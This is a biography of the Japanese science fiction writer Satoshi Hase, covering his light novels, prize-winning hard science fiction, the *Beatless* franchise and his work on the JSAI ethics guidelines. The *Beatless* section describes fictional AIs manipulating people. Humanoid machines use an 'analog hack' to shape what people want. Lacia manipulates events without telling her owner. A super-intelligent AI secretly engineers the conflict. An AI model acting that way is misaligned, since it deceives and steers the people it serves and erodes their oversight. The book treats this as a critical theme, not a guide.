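# Satoshi Hase: a professional biography of the Japanese science fiction writer

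## Debut and the light novels, 2001 to 2011

Satoshi Hase (長谷敏司) is a Japanese science fiction writer, born in Osaka in 1974, whose best-known books are about people living with artificial minds and bodies. Readers interested in AI mostly know him for *Beatless*, a 2012 novel about a society that leaves much of its daily running to humanoid machines. The novel became a television anime in 2018. Hase has twice won the Nihon SF Taisho, the grand prize of Japan's professional science fiction writers. He belongs to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence and, according to Musekai, works part-time in a laboratory working on AI and natural language.

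Hase began his career writing paperbacks for teenagers. The online profile *Satoshi Hase* gives his date of birth as 18 March 1974. It lists a degree from Kansai University, an undated period as a teacher and a first prize-winning manuscript in 2001, when he was 26 or 27.

### Light novels and the newcomer contest

Light novels are Japanese popular fiction aimed mainly at teenagers and young adults, sold as illustrated paperbacks and often in long series. English-language profiles of Hase tend to classify this part of his work as "young adult", a label that roughly fits the readership but leaves out the format.

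Illustrations are a fixed part of that format, and a writer and artist usually work together for only one series. In MIPON's *Our Last Crusade or the Rise of a New World Interview*, a light-novel author calls having a new illustrator for each series "quite normal", and an assistant editor says this happens in about 98% of cases. Manga Passion's *Interview mit Hobby-Japan-Chefredakteur Ryo Kinoshita*, a German interview with a light-novel editor from late 2023, opens by noting that very few titles get an adaptation of any kind, although many foreign readers first find the original book through an anime or manga version.

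Publishers group their light novels under labels, which can recruit new writers through contests. Newcomers submit manuscripts for prizes at several levels, and even a lower prize can lead to a published book. Hazuki Minase, a near-contemporary of Hase at the rival label Dengeki Bunko, started this way. As the profile *Hazuki Minase* records, he won a judges' encouragement award at the tenth Dengeki Novel Prize in 2003. The winning manuscript was published as his first book in 2004, and he went on to write several series for the label.

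Hase debuted through the equivalent contest at Sneaker Bunko, the Sneaker Award (Sneaker Taishō). Sneaker Bunko belongs to Kadokawa, though the profile *Satoshi Hase* mistakenly attributes the award to Kodansha, another large Japanese publisher. Kadokawa still publishes under the label. *にじさんじVTuber・健屋花那氏、小説家・斜線堂有紀氏激賞！*, a notice on its website, advertises a Sneaker Bunko time-loop novel released on 1 December 2026. Kadokawa also published Hase's long light-novel series and later *Beatless*.

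### The writers' jury and the convention vote

Publishers run newcomer contests to find authors they can sell. The two other prizes in Hase's record, the Seiun Award and the Nihon SF Taisho Award, honour work that has already been published. "Seiun" means "nebula", but the Seiun Award resembles the American Hugo, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on. The Nihon SF Taisho Award is closer to the American Nebula, which a professional writers' association gives.

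That prize is the Seiun Award, which is named after *Seiun*, a one-issue magazine from 1954. Members of the annual Japan Science Fiction Convention vote on it. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Seiun Award*, a fan organisation draws up a list of recommendations, but voters may choose any qualifying work. By custom they don't vote for a serial until it has ended, so a popular series can go years without recognition. Yūichi Sasamoto's *ARIEL* began in 1986 and won in 2005, after its twentieth and final volume. Voters often ignore the custom, though, and Chōhei Kanbayashi's *Yukikaze* series has won three times.

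Seiun winners come disproportionately from the publisher Hayakawa and its *S-F Magazine*, so much so that SF Encyclopedia remarks that "a cynic might suggest they should be called the Hayakawa Awards". The Seiun has separate categories for foreign fiction, and the Canadian novelist Robert J. Sawyer won one of them in the summer of Hase's debut year, at the fortieth national convention in Chiba. His press release, *Canadian Robert J. Sawyer Wins Japan's Top Science Fiction Award* (2001), describes the Seiun as the country's highest honour in the field, but it is a winner's publicity, and the Nihon SF Taisho has at least as good a claim.

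The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan have given the Taisho ("grand prize") since 1980. A small jury chooses the winner, who receives a certificate, a trophy and one million yen. File 770's *45th Japan SF Grand Prize* lists five jurors for that year: Haruna Ikezawa, Nozomi Omori, Yūki Shasendō, Tōya Tachihara and Jōji Hayashi. Ikezawa and Hayashi had both won Seiun Awards for their own fiction. The jury also has a connection to the light-novel label Sneaker Bunko, since Kadokawa used praise from Shasendō and one other person to advertise the label's December 2026 novel.

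Novels compete for the Taisho with films, anime, manga and criticism. The anime *Neon Genesis Evangelion* shared the 1997 prize with a novel by Miyuki Miyabe, and the 45th went to a manga, Haruko Ichikawa's *Land of the Lustrous*. The writers' association announces each year's prize the following February, so Hase's first win appears under 2014 in some lists and 2015 in others.

### *Rakuen* and *Circlet Girl*

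Hase's entry for the sixth Sneaker Award became his first book in 2001. Its title, 戦略拠点32098 楽園, means "Strategic Point 32098: Paradise" and is usually shortened to the last word, *Rakuen*. English-language accounts of Hase tend to omit the book. Musekai's list of his novels doesn't include it, and the profile *Satoshi Hase* mentions the award but not the book.

His main work of the decade was *Circlet Girl* (*Enkan Shōjo*), which Musekai dates from 2005 to 2011 and lists as published by Kadokawa. The profile *Satoshi Hase* describes it as a novel published in 2005, but the longer dates fit a light-novel series that began that year. Hase was therefore writing it from his early thirties until he was 36 or 37, and the series takes up more than half of the period between his debut and *Beatless*.

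The six-year run of *Circlet Girl* suggests that it had readers, since a commercial label has little reason to keep a series going that long without them, but this is inferred from the dates rather than from sales figures. Convention voters usually consider a series once it has finished, so *Circlet Girl* would have come into contention after it ended in 2011. The following year's Seiun for best Japanese novel went instead to Yasumi Kobayashi's *Tengoku to jigoku* ("Heaven and Hell"). Hase is not among the winners that SF Encyclopedia lists in either Japanese fiction category up to 2021, and none of his light novels won the Taisho.

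Light-novel writers could still win the prizes. Hōsuke Nojiri had started in 1992 with books based on a game, and his *Rocket Girls* series used the light-novel form for hard science fiction, meaning stories whose plots depend on science or technology worked out in consistent detail. In the series, girls go into space because they weigh less than other astronauts. Nojiri won the Seiun for best Japanese novel in 2002 and again in 2003, so when Hase was starting out there was a recent example of a writer with both light-novel and science fiction readers.

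The lack of a Seiun may have limited the reach of Hase's early work abroad. According to SF Encyclopedia, a win in this century has usually been enough to attract English-language publishers that specialise in Japanese science fiction. Adaptation is the other common route abroad, but all four credits in Anime News Network's *Satoshi HASE* are for *Beatless*, a later work, and its offshoots. For most of his first decade, Hase wrote mainly young adult books and some hard science fiction, though a reader who knows him only in English could easily assume the reverse.

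Hase wrote light novels and hard science fiction during the same period. *Anata no Tame no Monogatari* ("A Story for You"), his first hard science fiction book for Hayakawa, appeared in 2009, two years before *Circlet Girl* ended at Kadokawa.

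## Hard science fiction for Hayakawa: three books and their prizes

Hayakawa, Japan's main science fiction publisher, brought out Hase's *Anata no Tame no Monogatari* in 2009, the story collection *My Humanity* in 2014 and the novel *Protocol of Humanity* in 2022. Each is complete in one volume, unlike *Circlet Girl*, a series that ran for six years. The readership also changed, because Hayakawa's books reach the convention-goers and professional writers who decide the Seiun and the Taisho. All three books won the Taisho or were shortlisted for it.

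### *Anata no Tame no Monogatari* and the year of *Harmony*

The 2009 novel is about a dying researcher and an artificial personality whose job is to write stories. It reached the final round of the 30th Taisho the same year. Egan Loo lists five nominees in *Guin Saga's Kurimoto Wins Japanese Sci-Fi Writers Award*. The other four included *Unbroken Arrow* by Chōhei Kanbayashi, already a much-honoured writer, and *Harmony* by Project Itoh, which won.

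Project Itoh (Itō Keikaku) was the pen name of a novelist born in the same year as Hase. He had died that March, aged 34, so the prize was posthumous. According to *伊藤計劃葬送* (2025), a Japanese essay whose title means roughly "A Funeral for Project Itoh", he made his debut at Hayakawa in 2007 with *Genocidal Organ* and the following year wrote a novel based on the video game *Metal Gear Solid*. *Harmony* was his second original novel. Hase had been publishing for six years longer than Itoh but had started writing hard science fiction novels later.

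Both books centre on illness, but on very different scales. Itoh's *Harmony* is about what happens when a whole society organises itself around health. In a passage that Taillandier quotes in a scholarly article, radiation has produced a flood of unknown viruses, and the world has turned overnight from a capitalist society into a "medical welfare society". Hase's novel follows one patient, whom medicine cannot save, and the machine she works with.

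Itoh's reputation kept growing after the prize. In July 2011 Hayakawa's *S-F Magazine* ran a special feature, "After Project Itoh". *伊藤計劃葬送* credits that feature with making him a turning point in Japanese science fiction. Hayakawa had an interest in the idea, since it owned both the magazine and Itoh's novels. Still, Hase's first hard science fiction novel had come out in a year that people would remember for Itoh's book.

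### *My Humanity*

Hase's second Hayakawa book, a collection of short stories, won the 35th Taisho, the prize for 2014. It shared the award with *Orbital Cloud*, a novel by Taiyō Fujii. By then Hayakawa, Japan's most established science fiction house, published both writers. Hase had come to it from light novels, and Fujii from even further outside, as a self-publisher. Fujii released his first novel, *Gene Mapper*, as an e-book in 2012, and it topped Amazon Japan's list of that year's Kindle fiction. Hayakawa issued a revised version in 2013.

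*Orbital Cloud* also won the 2015 Seiun for best Japanese novel. *My Humanity*, a collection, could not win a Seiun as a book, because the Seiun awards for Japanese fiction go to novels and individual short stories. A Taisho jury can honour a collection as a whole.

Hase also wrote short fiction for other publishers. Musekai lists "Babel" in a 2014 anthology from Kawade and another story in *Visions*, which Kodansha published in 2016. His next prize-winning book for Hayakawa was a novel, eight years after *My Humanity*.

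### *Protocol of Humanity*

In *プロトコル・オブ・ヒューマニティ*, Tsuneaki Godo is a contemporary dancer who "aspires to the forefront of physical expression", according to the blurb on the language-learning site Natively. He loses his right leg in an accident and begins to wear a prosthesis controlled by AI. According to the National Diet Library's catalogue entry, Godo then tries to express in dance the "protocol" of humanity, the procedures that separate a human being's dancing from a robot's, and finds a new hell waiting for him.

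The prosthesis makes that question hard to avoid. Unlike a passive artificial leg, which moves only as the dancer's body makes it move, a leg with its own controller also makes its own adjustments, so part of what an audience sees is a machine moving. Godo can't look for the difference between human and robot dance by comparing himself with a robot, because his own dancing is partly robotic.

"Protocol" is an awkward word for what Godo wants. Engineers use it for the rules that let machines exchange signals, and the Japanese summary explains it with *tetsuzuki*, an everyday word for a procedure. But a procedure can be written down and handed to somebody else. If Godo could set out the steps that make a dance human, a robot could presumably follow them, and they would no longer distinguish human dancing from a robot's. If he can't, it's hard to see how he could teach them to his leg.

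Hase tests his machines on dance in this book and on storytelling in the 2009 novel. Success in these arts is harder to judge than in chess or medical diagnosis, and an audience may care who made the work as well as how good it is. Dance also requires a body, which an artificial personality writing stories doesn't need.

### Two prizes for one novel

*Protocol of Humanity* won the 2023 Seiun for best Japanese novel, which the national convention presented in Saitama on 5 August. It was Hase's first Seiun for fiction, 22 years after his debut. On 19 February 2024 the writers' association announced that the book had also won the 44th Taisho. The results came six months apart because the prizes cover different periods. The 2023 Seiun was for work published in 2022, while that round of the Taisho covered September 2022 to August 2023. Hayakawa had published the novel in October 2022, which made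 it eligible for both.

Locus' *2023 Seiun Awards Winners* (2023) lists eight nominees for best Japanese novel. Hase won with a 292-page book. The other nominees included Toh EnJoe's *Godzilla Singular Point* and Satoshi Ogawa's *The Map and the Fist*, which had been a finalist for the previous Taisho. Also nominated was *Mushoku Tensei*, a 26-volume series of light novels, the format Hase used to write in.

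The Taisho jury gave the grand prize to *Protocol of Humanity* alone, although two works had shared it in the 41st round, the 43rd round and the year *My Humanity* won.

One reservation about these honours is that Hayakawa published all three books, and the Seiun has a reputation for favouring it. But only three of the eight novels on the 2023 ballot were Hayakawa's, so voters had plenty of alternatives. The objection is weaker still for the Taisho. According to File 770's lists, Hayakawa had finalists in the 43rd and 45th rounds, before and after Hase's second win, but none of its books won the grand prize in either round.

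## Beatless and its adaptations

Hase wrote *Beatless*, a long hard-science-fiction novel about a teenage boy and a humanoid machine, for Kadokawa between his first two books for Hayakawa. The project began with drawings by the illustrator redjuice, who had designed the machines before Hase joined.

### From figures to a novel

redjuice gives the order of events in Tokyo Otaku Mode's *Special Interview*, from 2014. An early version of the project existed in about 2009 and also involved Masamune Shirow, the manga artist who created *Ghost in the Shell*. The character designs date from then. The project resumed in 2011 under the name *Beatless*, starting with a figure of the heroine, Lacia, from the toy maker Good Smile Company. Hase then came in and worked out the overall plot and the main characters' personalities and backgrounds. redjuice completed the visuals after that and stayed in close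 contact with him as the novel went on.

A post on the video-game site Giant Bomb, *Thoughts on Beatless by Satoshi Hase*, gives a blunter account of the commission, in which Kadokawa's anime magazine *Newtype* ran the project and hired Hase to write a story that would help sell designs of five pretty girls. The post also reports that Hase, in his afterword to the paperback, says he had carte blanche as long as he used all five. It isn't a strong source, because it dates redjuice's designs to 2012, when the serial was already well under way. But redjuice also credits Hase with the plot and the characters, which is consistent with his having had a free hand. The same post mentions that Hase also worked with other people's material when he novelised the video game *Metal Gear Solid 3*.

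*Newtype* serialized *Beatless* from June 2011, the year *Circlet Girl* ended, to July 2012. Kadokawa published the book in October 2012 as a hardcover of 649 pages, according to Author Wars' *Beatless*. The Giant Bomb post notes that each instalment has its own location and action scene, which would have helped keep magazine readers going through such a long story.

### The world of 2105

The story takes place in 2105, about fifty years after computers overtook human intelligence. Several super-intelligent AIs around the world produce "Red Boxes", products that people don't fully understand and couldn't make themselves.

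Most people deal with a simpler machine, the hIE, or Humanoid Interface Element. They look and act like people, and they do much of the service work and housework. An ordinary hIE has no independent mind, only a connection to a cloud network. In *BEATLESS Episodes 1-2*, a review of the anime, Martin explains that Lacia gets most of her abilities by downloading skills from cloud servers when she needs them. Characters in the *Ghost in the Shell* anime had already downloaded skills into their bodies, but Martin couldn't think of an earlier series that used a cloud server to do it.

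Higgins, a super-intelligent AI at the company Memeframe, is responsible for keeping those skills up to date as the world changes. As Martin explains in *Beatless Final Stage*, Higgins tries to anticipate what people will want and invent, so that hIEs can respond properly to new things. In the process, it routinely works out inventions that no human has made yet. Late in the story, the characters argue about whether to connect a super-intelligent AI to a network after keeping it isolated all its life.

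Arato Endo, a 17-year-old high school student, is kind to hIEs and treats them as people, which his friends find odd. One night in April he is walking home from the shops when a shower of what look like flower petals makes the automated machines around him malfunction, and an hIE attacks him. Lacia, an hIE carrying a black coffin-shaped device, comes to his rescue. During the fight she asks him to become her owner and explains the terms.

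This contract scene interrupts the action, as a reviewer for Anime Feminist complained, but much of the later story depends on it, because an owner is legally responsible for whatever his hIE does. Arato agrees to this while somebody is trying to kill him, and only has time to think about it afterwards. Martin's *Episode 7* review describes a scene that seems to be about doughnuts until Arato starts to consider what he has taken on, now that another of the advanced machines has almost certainly killed a helicopter pilot.

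That machine, Snowdrop, is one of five, including Lacia, that escaped from a Memeframe laboratory. Snowdrop makes the petals, tiny drones that take over other devices. Kouka specialises in combat and contacts Arato's friend Kengo, who works for a terrorist group called the Antibody Network. Methode is faster and stronger than Lacia. For most of the later story, her owner is Arato's best friend, Ryo Kaidai, whose father founded Memeframe. Saturnus, later called Mariage, carries a manufacturing device, and her owner, Erica Burrows, keeps her out of most of the fighting.

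Lacia's strength is planning. The contest among the five becomes a fight over how people should live with AIs cleverer than they are. In *Beatless, Vol. 2*, a review on his blog A Case Suitable for Treatment, Sean Gaffney (2020) describes Higgins as so frustrated with its position that it engineered the whole affair in order to move forward.

### The analog hack

An analog hack exploits people's habit of responding to anything that looks human as if it were human, much as a computer hacker exploits flaws in code. Martin writes that hIEs seem human enough that people lower their guard without noticing, which leaves them open to manipulation for purposes such as crowd control.

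The anime shows this in its second episode, which Prime Video lists as "Analog Hacking". Arato's sister, Yuka, enters Lacia's picture in a modelling contest, and Lacia ends up in a fashion show. She and two other models walk through the city while drones film them, and vans stand by with music and special effects for the finale.

People on the street see a beautiful young woman who looks at ease in her clothes. They can hardly help reading her face and walk as they would anyone else's, and they infer that she feels confident and is enjoying herself, so they stop to watch. The fashion company gains most, because it gets a crowd for its clothes and a film of people admiring them. The crowd gets a free show, but nobody asked them whether they wanted to be in an advertisement.

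The hack doesn't require a lie, and it can work on somebody who knows that Lacia is a machine, as Arato does from the beginning. Lacia's looks change what the people watching feel like doing, but they could still walk away. A review on The Outerhaven therefore slightly overstates the effect when it describes hIEs as able to control minds in a limited way.

A humanlike machine can cause social conflict as well as ease it. Martin notes that some people never stop seeing hIEs as objects and react to them with hostility, much as people do to human groups they regard as alien.

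Arato is the story's longest-running case of analog hacking, and it's hard to separate the hack from ordinary attraction. An Anime News Network episode review suggests that the series equates analog hacking with the chemistry of love. The comparison has some merit, because people in love also respond to looks and gestures before they know much about the person. But a company can design Lacia's appearance for a purpose, aim it at whomever it likes, and do the same with thousands of other machines.

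### Trusting a machine without a heart

The title *Beatless* suggests a body with no heartbeat, and Lacia tells Arato early on that she has no soul and keeps insisting that she is a tool. Almost everyone else warns him about her. According to Martin's *BEATLESS Episode 14* review, the police regard him as gullible when they finally appear, with some reason, since Lacia manipulates events on a huge scale without telling him. Martin found the full extent of her plans "a little scary".

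The story still favours trusting Lacia. Gaffney writes that "we hate it" when Arato loses his nerve and begins to doubt her, even though the other characters have explained why she is dangerous. Arato's trust depends on a division of labour rather than on discovering that she has had a heart all along. He chooses the goal and answers for the result, while she works out how to get there. According to Martin, she can use her abilities to the full only because Arato makes the big decisions, so together they are a super-intelligent force.

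The weak point in this arrangement is that Arato might approve every plan and still have little say. Lacia predicts people far better than he does, and her appearance and manner have influenced him since they met. Martin partly raises this problem when he admits that the arrangement sounds like Lacia trying to make Arato feel useful, though he thinks it fits her view of herself.

The same issue came up in the 2014 interview. The musician kz, who produced an album for the project, said that a future in which machines did everything would be almost the same as being controlled by a computer. The interviewer answered that hIEs only automate what people already want. That fits a machine that cooks dinner on request, but not the analog hack, which changes what people want.

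In the final episodes, Arato and Lacia break into the underground facility that houses Higgins. According to the plot summary in Anime News Network's *Beatless Final Stage (TV)*, they hope to change people's views of AI, and several other super-intelligent AIs with conflicting aims attack them. Ryo, meanwhile, tries to persuade Memeframe's management to shut Higgins down to prove that people can stop a super-intelligent AI when they need to. This would give people a reason to trust such an AI that doesn't depend on whether it cares about them.

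Critics differed over what the ending settles. Martin thought the climax found "the perfect balance between machine logic and human emotion", but complained that it left unclear what Arato and Lacia had achieved. Gaffney saw a choice between humanity standing on the backs of its machines and holding their hands, and thought people had already chosen by making hIEs look human. Gaffney had heard that the novel and the anime end slightly differently, so Martin's complaint may not apply to the book. redjuice told Tokyo Otaku Mode that *Beatless* depicts the relationship between humans and objects without offering an answer.

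Some readers don't accept that the machines are heartless. Gaffney found it hard to hear a character talk about hIEs as if they were cars, because brief passages from the machines' point of view show that they have wants of their own. A mid-season review on Anime News Network argues that an hIE who acts beyond any reasonable extrapolation of her programming has moved from analog hacking to genuine kindness. This reading is natural, but a successful analog hack would also lead a viewer to it.

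### Manga, anime and translations

Kadokawa then published three manga spin-offs. Kila drew one volume of four-panel strips. Kagura Uguisu's *Beatless: Dystopia* ran in the magazine *Monthly Shōnen Ace* and came out in two volumes in 2012 and 2013. *Ptolemy's Singularity*, written by Gun Snark and drawn by Mitsuru Ohsaki, began online in April 2014 and ran to eight volumes. redjuice did not work on the spin-offs, but Anime News Network's page *Satoshi Hase* credits Hase with the "world design" of *Ptolemy's Singularity*. Hase has also released the setting of *Beatless* for others to use in their own work.

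A limited-edition set of an art book and a CD came out in 2014. For the CD, kz asked other musicians for songs on the theme of *Beatless* and let them choose the scenes and style. The musicians named their songs after things in the story.

The television anime, made by the studio Diomedéa, began in January 2018. Seiji Mizushima, who had directed *Mobile Suit Gundam 00*, directed it. Hase supervised the story, while Tatsuya Takahashi and Gō Zappa planned the series. Anime News Network doesn't list Hase among the scriptwriters for the last four episodes, so his role seems to have been overseeing other people's writing.

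The broadcast stopped in June after 20 episodes, as Tokyo Otaku Mode's *Beatless Final Stage* records, and the last four came out together at the end of September. Four recap episodes had also interrupted the run. The first had no new animation, and Martin worried that its title, "Intermission 001", meant more were coming. Amazon streamed the series outside Japan, and the Anime Feminist reviewer called it "damn near impossible to find" there.

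English readers could get the novel before the anime existed. Tokyo Otaku Mode, which sells Japanese pop-culture goods abroad, began publishing a translation online in late 2013, and Wit Studio animated redjuice's illustrations for it. Anime News Network's *Beatless (novel)* names Edwin Hawkes as the translator of that serial and lists a Spanish licence held by Norma Editorial. J-Novel Club, a publisher of light novels in English, later released a complete translation by Ben Gessel in two e-books. Storytel dates the first to 24 December 2019, and the second followed in 2020.

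J-Novel Club's involvement helps explain why English-language readers often take *Beatless* for a light novel. Gaffney calls the second volume the longest light novel he owns in digital form. redjuice also saw a light-novel element in *Beatless*, calling it a "girl falls out of the sky" story, but he also pointed to technology in it that he thought could arrive within fifty years.

### Prizes and objections

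*Beatless* was a finalist for the Nihon SF Taisho. Tokyo Otaku Mode calls this the 2014 award, but its interview dates from about April of that year, months before the jury could have chosen the 2014 winner, *My Humanity*, so the nomination must have been for the previous award, the 34th, announced in early 2014. According to the Giant Bomb post, *Beatless* also lost the Seiun to *The Empire of Corpses*, a novel that Project Itoh left unfinished when he died four years earlier and another writer completed. Hase had already lost the Taisho to Itoh's *Harmony*.

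The most common complaint about the book is its length. Gaffney enjoyed the action, especially a gunfight at an airport, but thought Hase could have split the two English volumes into four. He found the long discussions of what makes a human or an AI interesting at first but eventually exhausting. He thought the second volume took several hundred pages to repeat a point from the first.

Viewers of the anime had different complaints. The Outerhaven's reviewer couldn't tell after two episodes whether the show was a battle series, a romance or a story of everyday life. Reviews on Anime News Network praised the writing but repeatedly criticized the visuals. One said mediocre technical quality was the only thing holding the series back. Martin's final review gave the story a B+ and the animation a C+. He thought the long explanations slowed the plot, although they contained the most interesting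 ideas.

The sharpest criticism concerned the female designs. Anime Feminist's reviewer objected to Lacia's revealing outfit and to Arato staring at her breasts as she pours his tea. Lacia cooks, protects him, calls him "Owner" and has no will of her own, which the reviewer described as many fans' idea of a perfect girlfriend. The reviewer also compared her to Siri and Alexa, voice assistants that had female voices by default, and noted that the first episode has no male hIEs. A boy hIE appears later in the series, but all five advanced machines look female.

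The book is more restrained about sex than its illustrations might suggest. Lacia tells Arato several times that some of her functions are unavailable to him until he turns 18. Gaffney found the hIEs "strangely sexless", though according to the Giant Bomb post, people in this world do use them for sex. The post describes the covers as full of "male gazes" but still recommends the novel.

Hase's plot gives the designs a purpose, since an analog hack depends on a machine that people like looking at, and other characters repeatedly warn Arato that his weakness for Lacia is dangerous. This answers only part of the objection, because the designs came first and the project began by selling a figure of Lacia to people who liked how she looked.

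## Work with AI researchers and present activity

Hase was on the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's learned society for AI research, by June 2016, between the novel *Beatless* and its television version. JSAI had set up the committee in 2014, and he served alongside AI researchers who were drafting ethical guidelines for their field. Slides from a committee presentation that month list him as one of nine members, and he spoke at the committee's public discussion on 24 May 2017. It isn't clear when he joined or left. His term may have ended around 6 August 2018, when the committee announced a new chair and an updated list of members, but that is a guess.

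English readers could easily miss his part in the 2017 discussion. JSAI's *【Report】Open Discussion* (2017) lists a "Takashi Hase (SF Writer)" among the panelists but omits the panel session. The society's Japanese report, published under its Japanese name as 人工知能学会 (2017), includes what he said and gives his name as 長谷敏司, the characters on his books, so "Takashi" is a misreading of his given name.

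### A novelist among researchers

Six of the nine members worked at universities or research institutes. They included Toyoaki Nishida of Kyoto University, Hideaki Takeda of the National Institute of Informatics, and Koichi Hori and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo. Matsuo was chairing the committee by early 2017. The other three were Hase, described in the slides as a "science fiction and fantasy writer"; the science writer Katsue Nagakura; and Makoto Shiono of the consultancy IGPI.

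The committee gave no reason in its slides for including a novelist, but some of the concerns it listed were related to his work. AI had no clear definition, and forecasts of its progress varied widely. The members feared that, amid the AI boom, people outside the field would rush out something like "three laws of AI". The phrase recalls Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the rules in his stories that forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey. The members wanted a more careful debate and knew they would need a public voice to get one. A novelist who had already imagined a society full of AIs could help with that, as could a science writer.

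Matsuo told the 2017 audience that the committee had begun by trying to decide what the ethics of AI was. The members met repeatedly without reaching a conclusion and found it hard even to agree on what counted as AI. They decided to start with something more manageable, a code of conduct for researchers.

Before the 2017 discussion, the committee collected comments through an online form. One commenter suggested bringing in legal scholars and ethics specialists. Another traced the committee's origins to a dispute over a cover and asked it to clarify its position on freedom of expression.

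### The guidelines and the ninth article

The committee presented a draft at the society's annual conference in June 2016 and revised it that December, after comments from the public, ethics specialists and the society's editorial committee. Matsuo said the process was very hard work and drew plenty of complaints, and that the society's board had voted the text down once. The board approved a revised version in February 2017.

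*The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* has nine articles, and the first eight are about the conduct of the society's members. They must obey the law, respect privacy, try to make AI available fairly, and keep it safe and under control. They must not make false claims about their systems and must explain the systems' limits truthfully. If they find a danger, they must warn the public effectively, and nobody should suffer for reporting misuse. The eighth article asks them to improve the public's understanding of AI and to learn from the public's views of it.

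Most of this is uncontroversial, as the committee intended. As chair, Matsuo (2017) wrote that the guidelines were a basis for talking to the public and expressed "what is obvious", namely that the society does research for the public's benefit. He quoted Professor Shun Tutiya, who had praised the draft at the 2016 discussion because people needed to know that AI researchers "are not mad scientists". Matsuo added that there was no immediate plan to check papers or research projects against the guidelines.

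The English translation is stricter than the Japanese. In English, members "shall undertake and comply with these guidelines", but the Japanese preamble only asks them to try to act with the guidelines in mind. Takeda explained at the 2017 discussion that "should" in the draft became "strive to" during the board's deliberations, so that the guidelines wouldn't impose obligations. Nishida didn't expect the guidelines to lead straight to regulation, but he hoped researchers would feel some constraint, because he thought it was wrong to do research thinking only of papers and business.

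The ninth article applies to AI itself. It requires AI to follow the guidelines in the same way as JSAI members if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society", meaning society at large rather than the JSAI. The English translation again shifts the emphasis, because it reads like an order to the AI, while the Japanese requires the AI to be *able* to follow the guidelines. Matsuo described the rule as recursive. An AI advanced enough to fall under it would have to comply, and so would any AI it built.

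The committee had worried about hasty "three laws of AI", yet its chair compared Article 9 to Asimov's laws. Asimov's robots have the laws built in, whereas Article 9 only sets a condition for admitting AI to society, and Matsuo mainly wanted it to start arguments. He expected people to ask what it would mean for an AI to be a member of society, or whether a machine could follow an ethical code at all. He thought Japan was a good place to ask because characters such as Astro Boy and Doraemon had made it easy to imagine AI as part of society. At the discussion he added that Japan used more industrial robots per head than any other country and that people there felt little resistance to them. In Hase's *Beatless*, however, some people never accept the humanoid machines around them.

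There is no evidence that Hase wrote Article 9, though it sounds like something a science fiction writer would propose. The member who said publicly that he had pushed for it was Nishida, a computer scientist. He said AI was beginning to make decisions that affected people's lives and property, as in self-driving cars and financial trading, but people's social and legal wisdom was all about dealing with other people. He thought giving AI some kind of social standing, perhaps like that of a company, would let people apply some of that wisdom to it.

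### Hase on Article 9

The 2017 discussion was held at the society's annual conference, and nearly half the audience came from outside the society. The guest, Danit Gal, represented an AI ethics initiative at the IEEE, the international engineers' association. She admired the guidelines for holding researchers and their technology to the same high standard, which she called revolutionary, but she had doubts about Article 9. Because people don't fully understand human intelligence, she wondered how they could build a machine that met human standards, or whether they should try to make one in their own image. She also saw a possible double standard in expecting machines to be as responsible as people when no machine could yet take responsibility for anything.

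人工知能学会 (Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence) records two contributions from Hase, both on Article 9. In the first, he said that one easily understood reason for using a human standard is that nobody can currently define anything more ethical than a human being. He thought the society might have to rewrite the article if AI became more ethical than people, or if research exposed decisive errors in human cognition that AI could avoid.

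Hase treated human ethics as the best standard available for now, but one that might not stay the best. Of his two reasons for a rewrite, the second would be easier to establish. People could recognise that an AI had become more ethical than they were only by relying on the judgement it had supposedly surpassed, whereas psychologists can test for particular errors in human thinking. Hase had already built *Beatless* around one such weakness, the one behind the analog hack, which the machines in the story use against people. An AI that avoids a human error is therefore not necessarily safer for the humans who still make it.

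Hori, who spoke next, said the committee took no position on whether AI was equal, superior or inferior to people. He thought society as a whole should decide that.

The panel then moved on to weapons, and Gal asked the engineers whether they should build something just because they could. Satoshi Kurihara of the University of Electro-Communications answered that engineers couldn't promise not to. He regarded existing AI as a tool, but wondered what a more autonomous machine would do if its only instruction was to keep its master comfortable. Takeda said he would also build whatever was technically possible, though he admitted that nobody could be sure the result would improve anything. He suggested that the next generation of AI researchers might have to assess the social risks of their own inventions. Hori said he would never do military research, but pointed out that someone could use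 even a shogi (Japanese chess) program to plan military strategy.

Nishida objected to treating autonomy as bad in itself. He said a person using AI as a mere tool might act unethically, and he was willing to bet that a person working with an autonomous AI would do better. When Gal asked whether an AI partner should have freedom of expression, Nishida said yes, because it might have better ideas than the people it worked with. He left open whether it should make the final decision.

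Hase's second contribution, straight after this, was more cautious. He said that an AI must be able to communicate well enough to fulfil its responsibilities if it is to become a member of society, or something close to one. He thought it would be impossible to give an AI the same rights as a human without that ability, and that an AI that couldn't account for itself would also have a hard time becoming a member of society.

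This fits the guidelines well. A machine that followed the sixth article as a human member does would have to explain its own limits truthfully, and under the seventh it would have to warn people about dangers it had found. Both require communication. Hase's condition also partly answers Gal, because it ties an AI's rights to its ability to bear duties.

A machine might explain its actions very well and still be unable to take responsibility for them. In 2017 communication seemed a serious obstacle. Chatbots have since become fluent, but an explanation can be false, and even a true one doesn't compensate anyone for the damage. Nishida's comparison with companies may be more helpful here, since a company can own property and pay damages. The problem doesn't arise in *Beatless*, because the owner is responsible for what the machine does.

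### A laboratory, a story and a handbook

Hase's part-time post in a laboratory that studies AI and natural language suggests a closer connection with research than occasional committee meetings would. Musekai's profile doesn't name the laboratory or describe his duties. The profile is undated, but it mentions the 2018 anime of *Beatless* and none of the prizes for *Protocol of Humanity*, so it probably describes his situation around 2020, and he may no longer have the job. The laboratory's subject suits him, since his first hard science fiction novel was about an artificial personality that writes stories.

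In 2016, while he was on the ethics committee, Hase contributed a story to an anthology whose title means "Can AI and Humans Coexist?". Musekai lists Kadokawa as the publisher, but the book appears to be the collection that Hayakawa produced with the JSAI. The story's title, *Shigoto ga itsumade tattemo owaranai ken*, means roughly "The Matter of the Work That Never Ends, However Long It Takes". Light novels often have titles that describe a situation and end in *ken* ("matter"), so the title seems to be a joke drawn from his earlier work as a light novelist.

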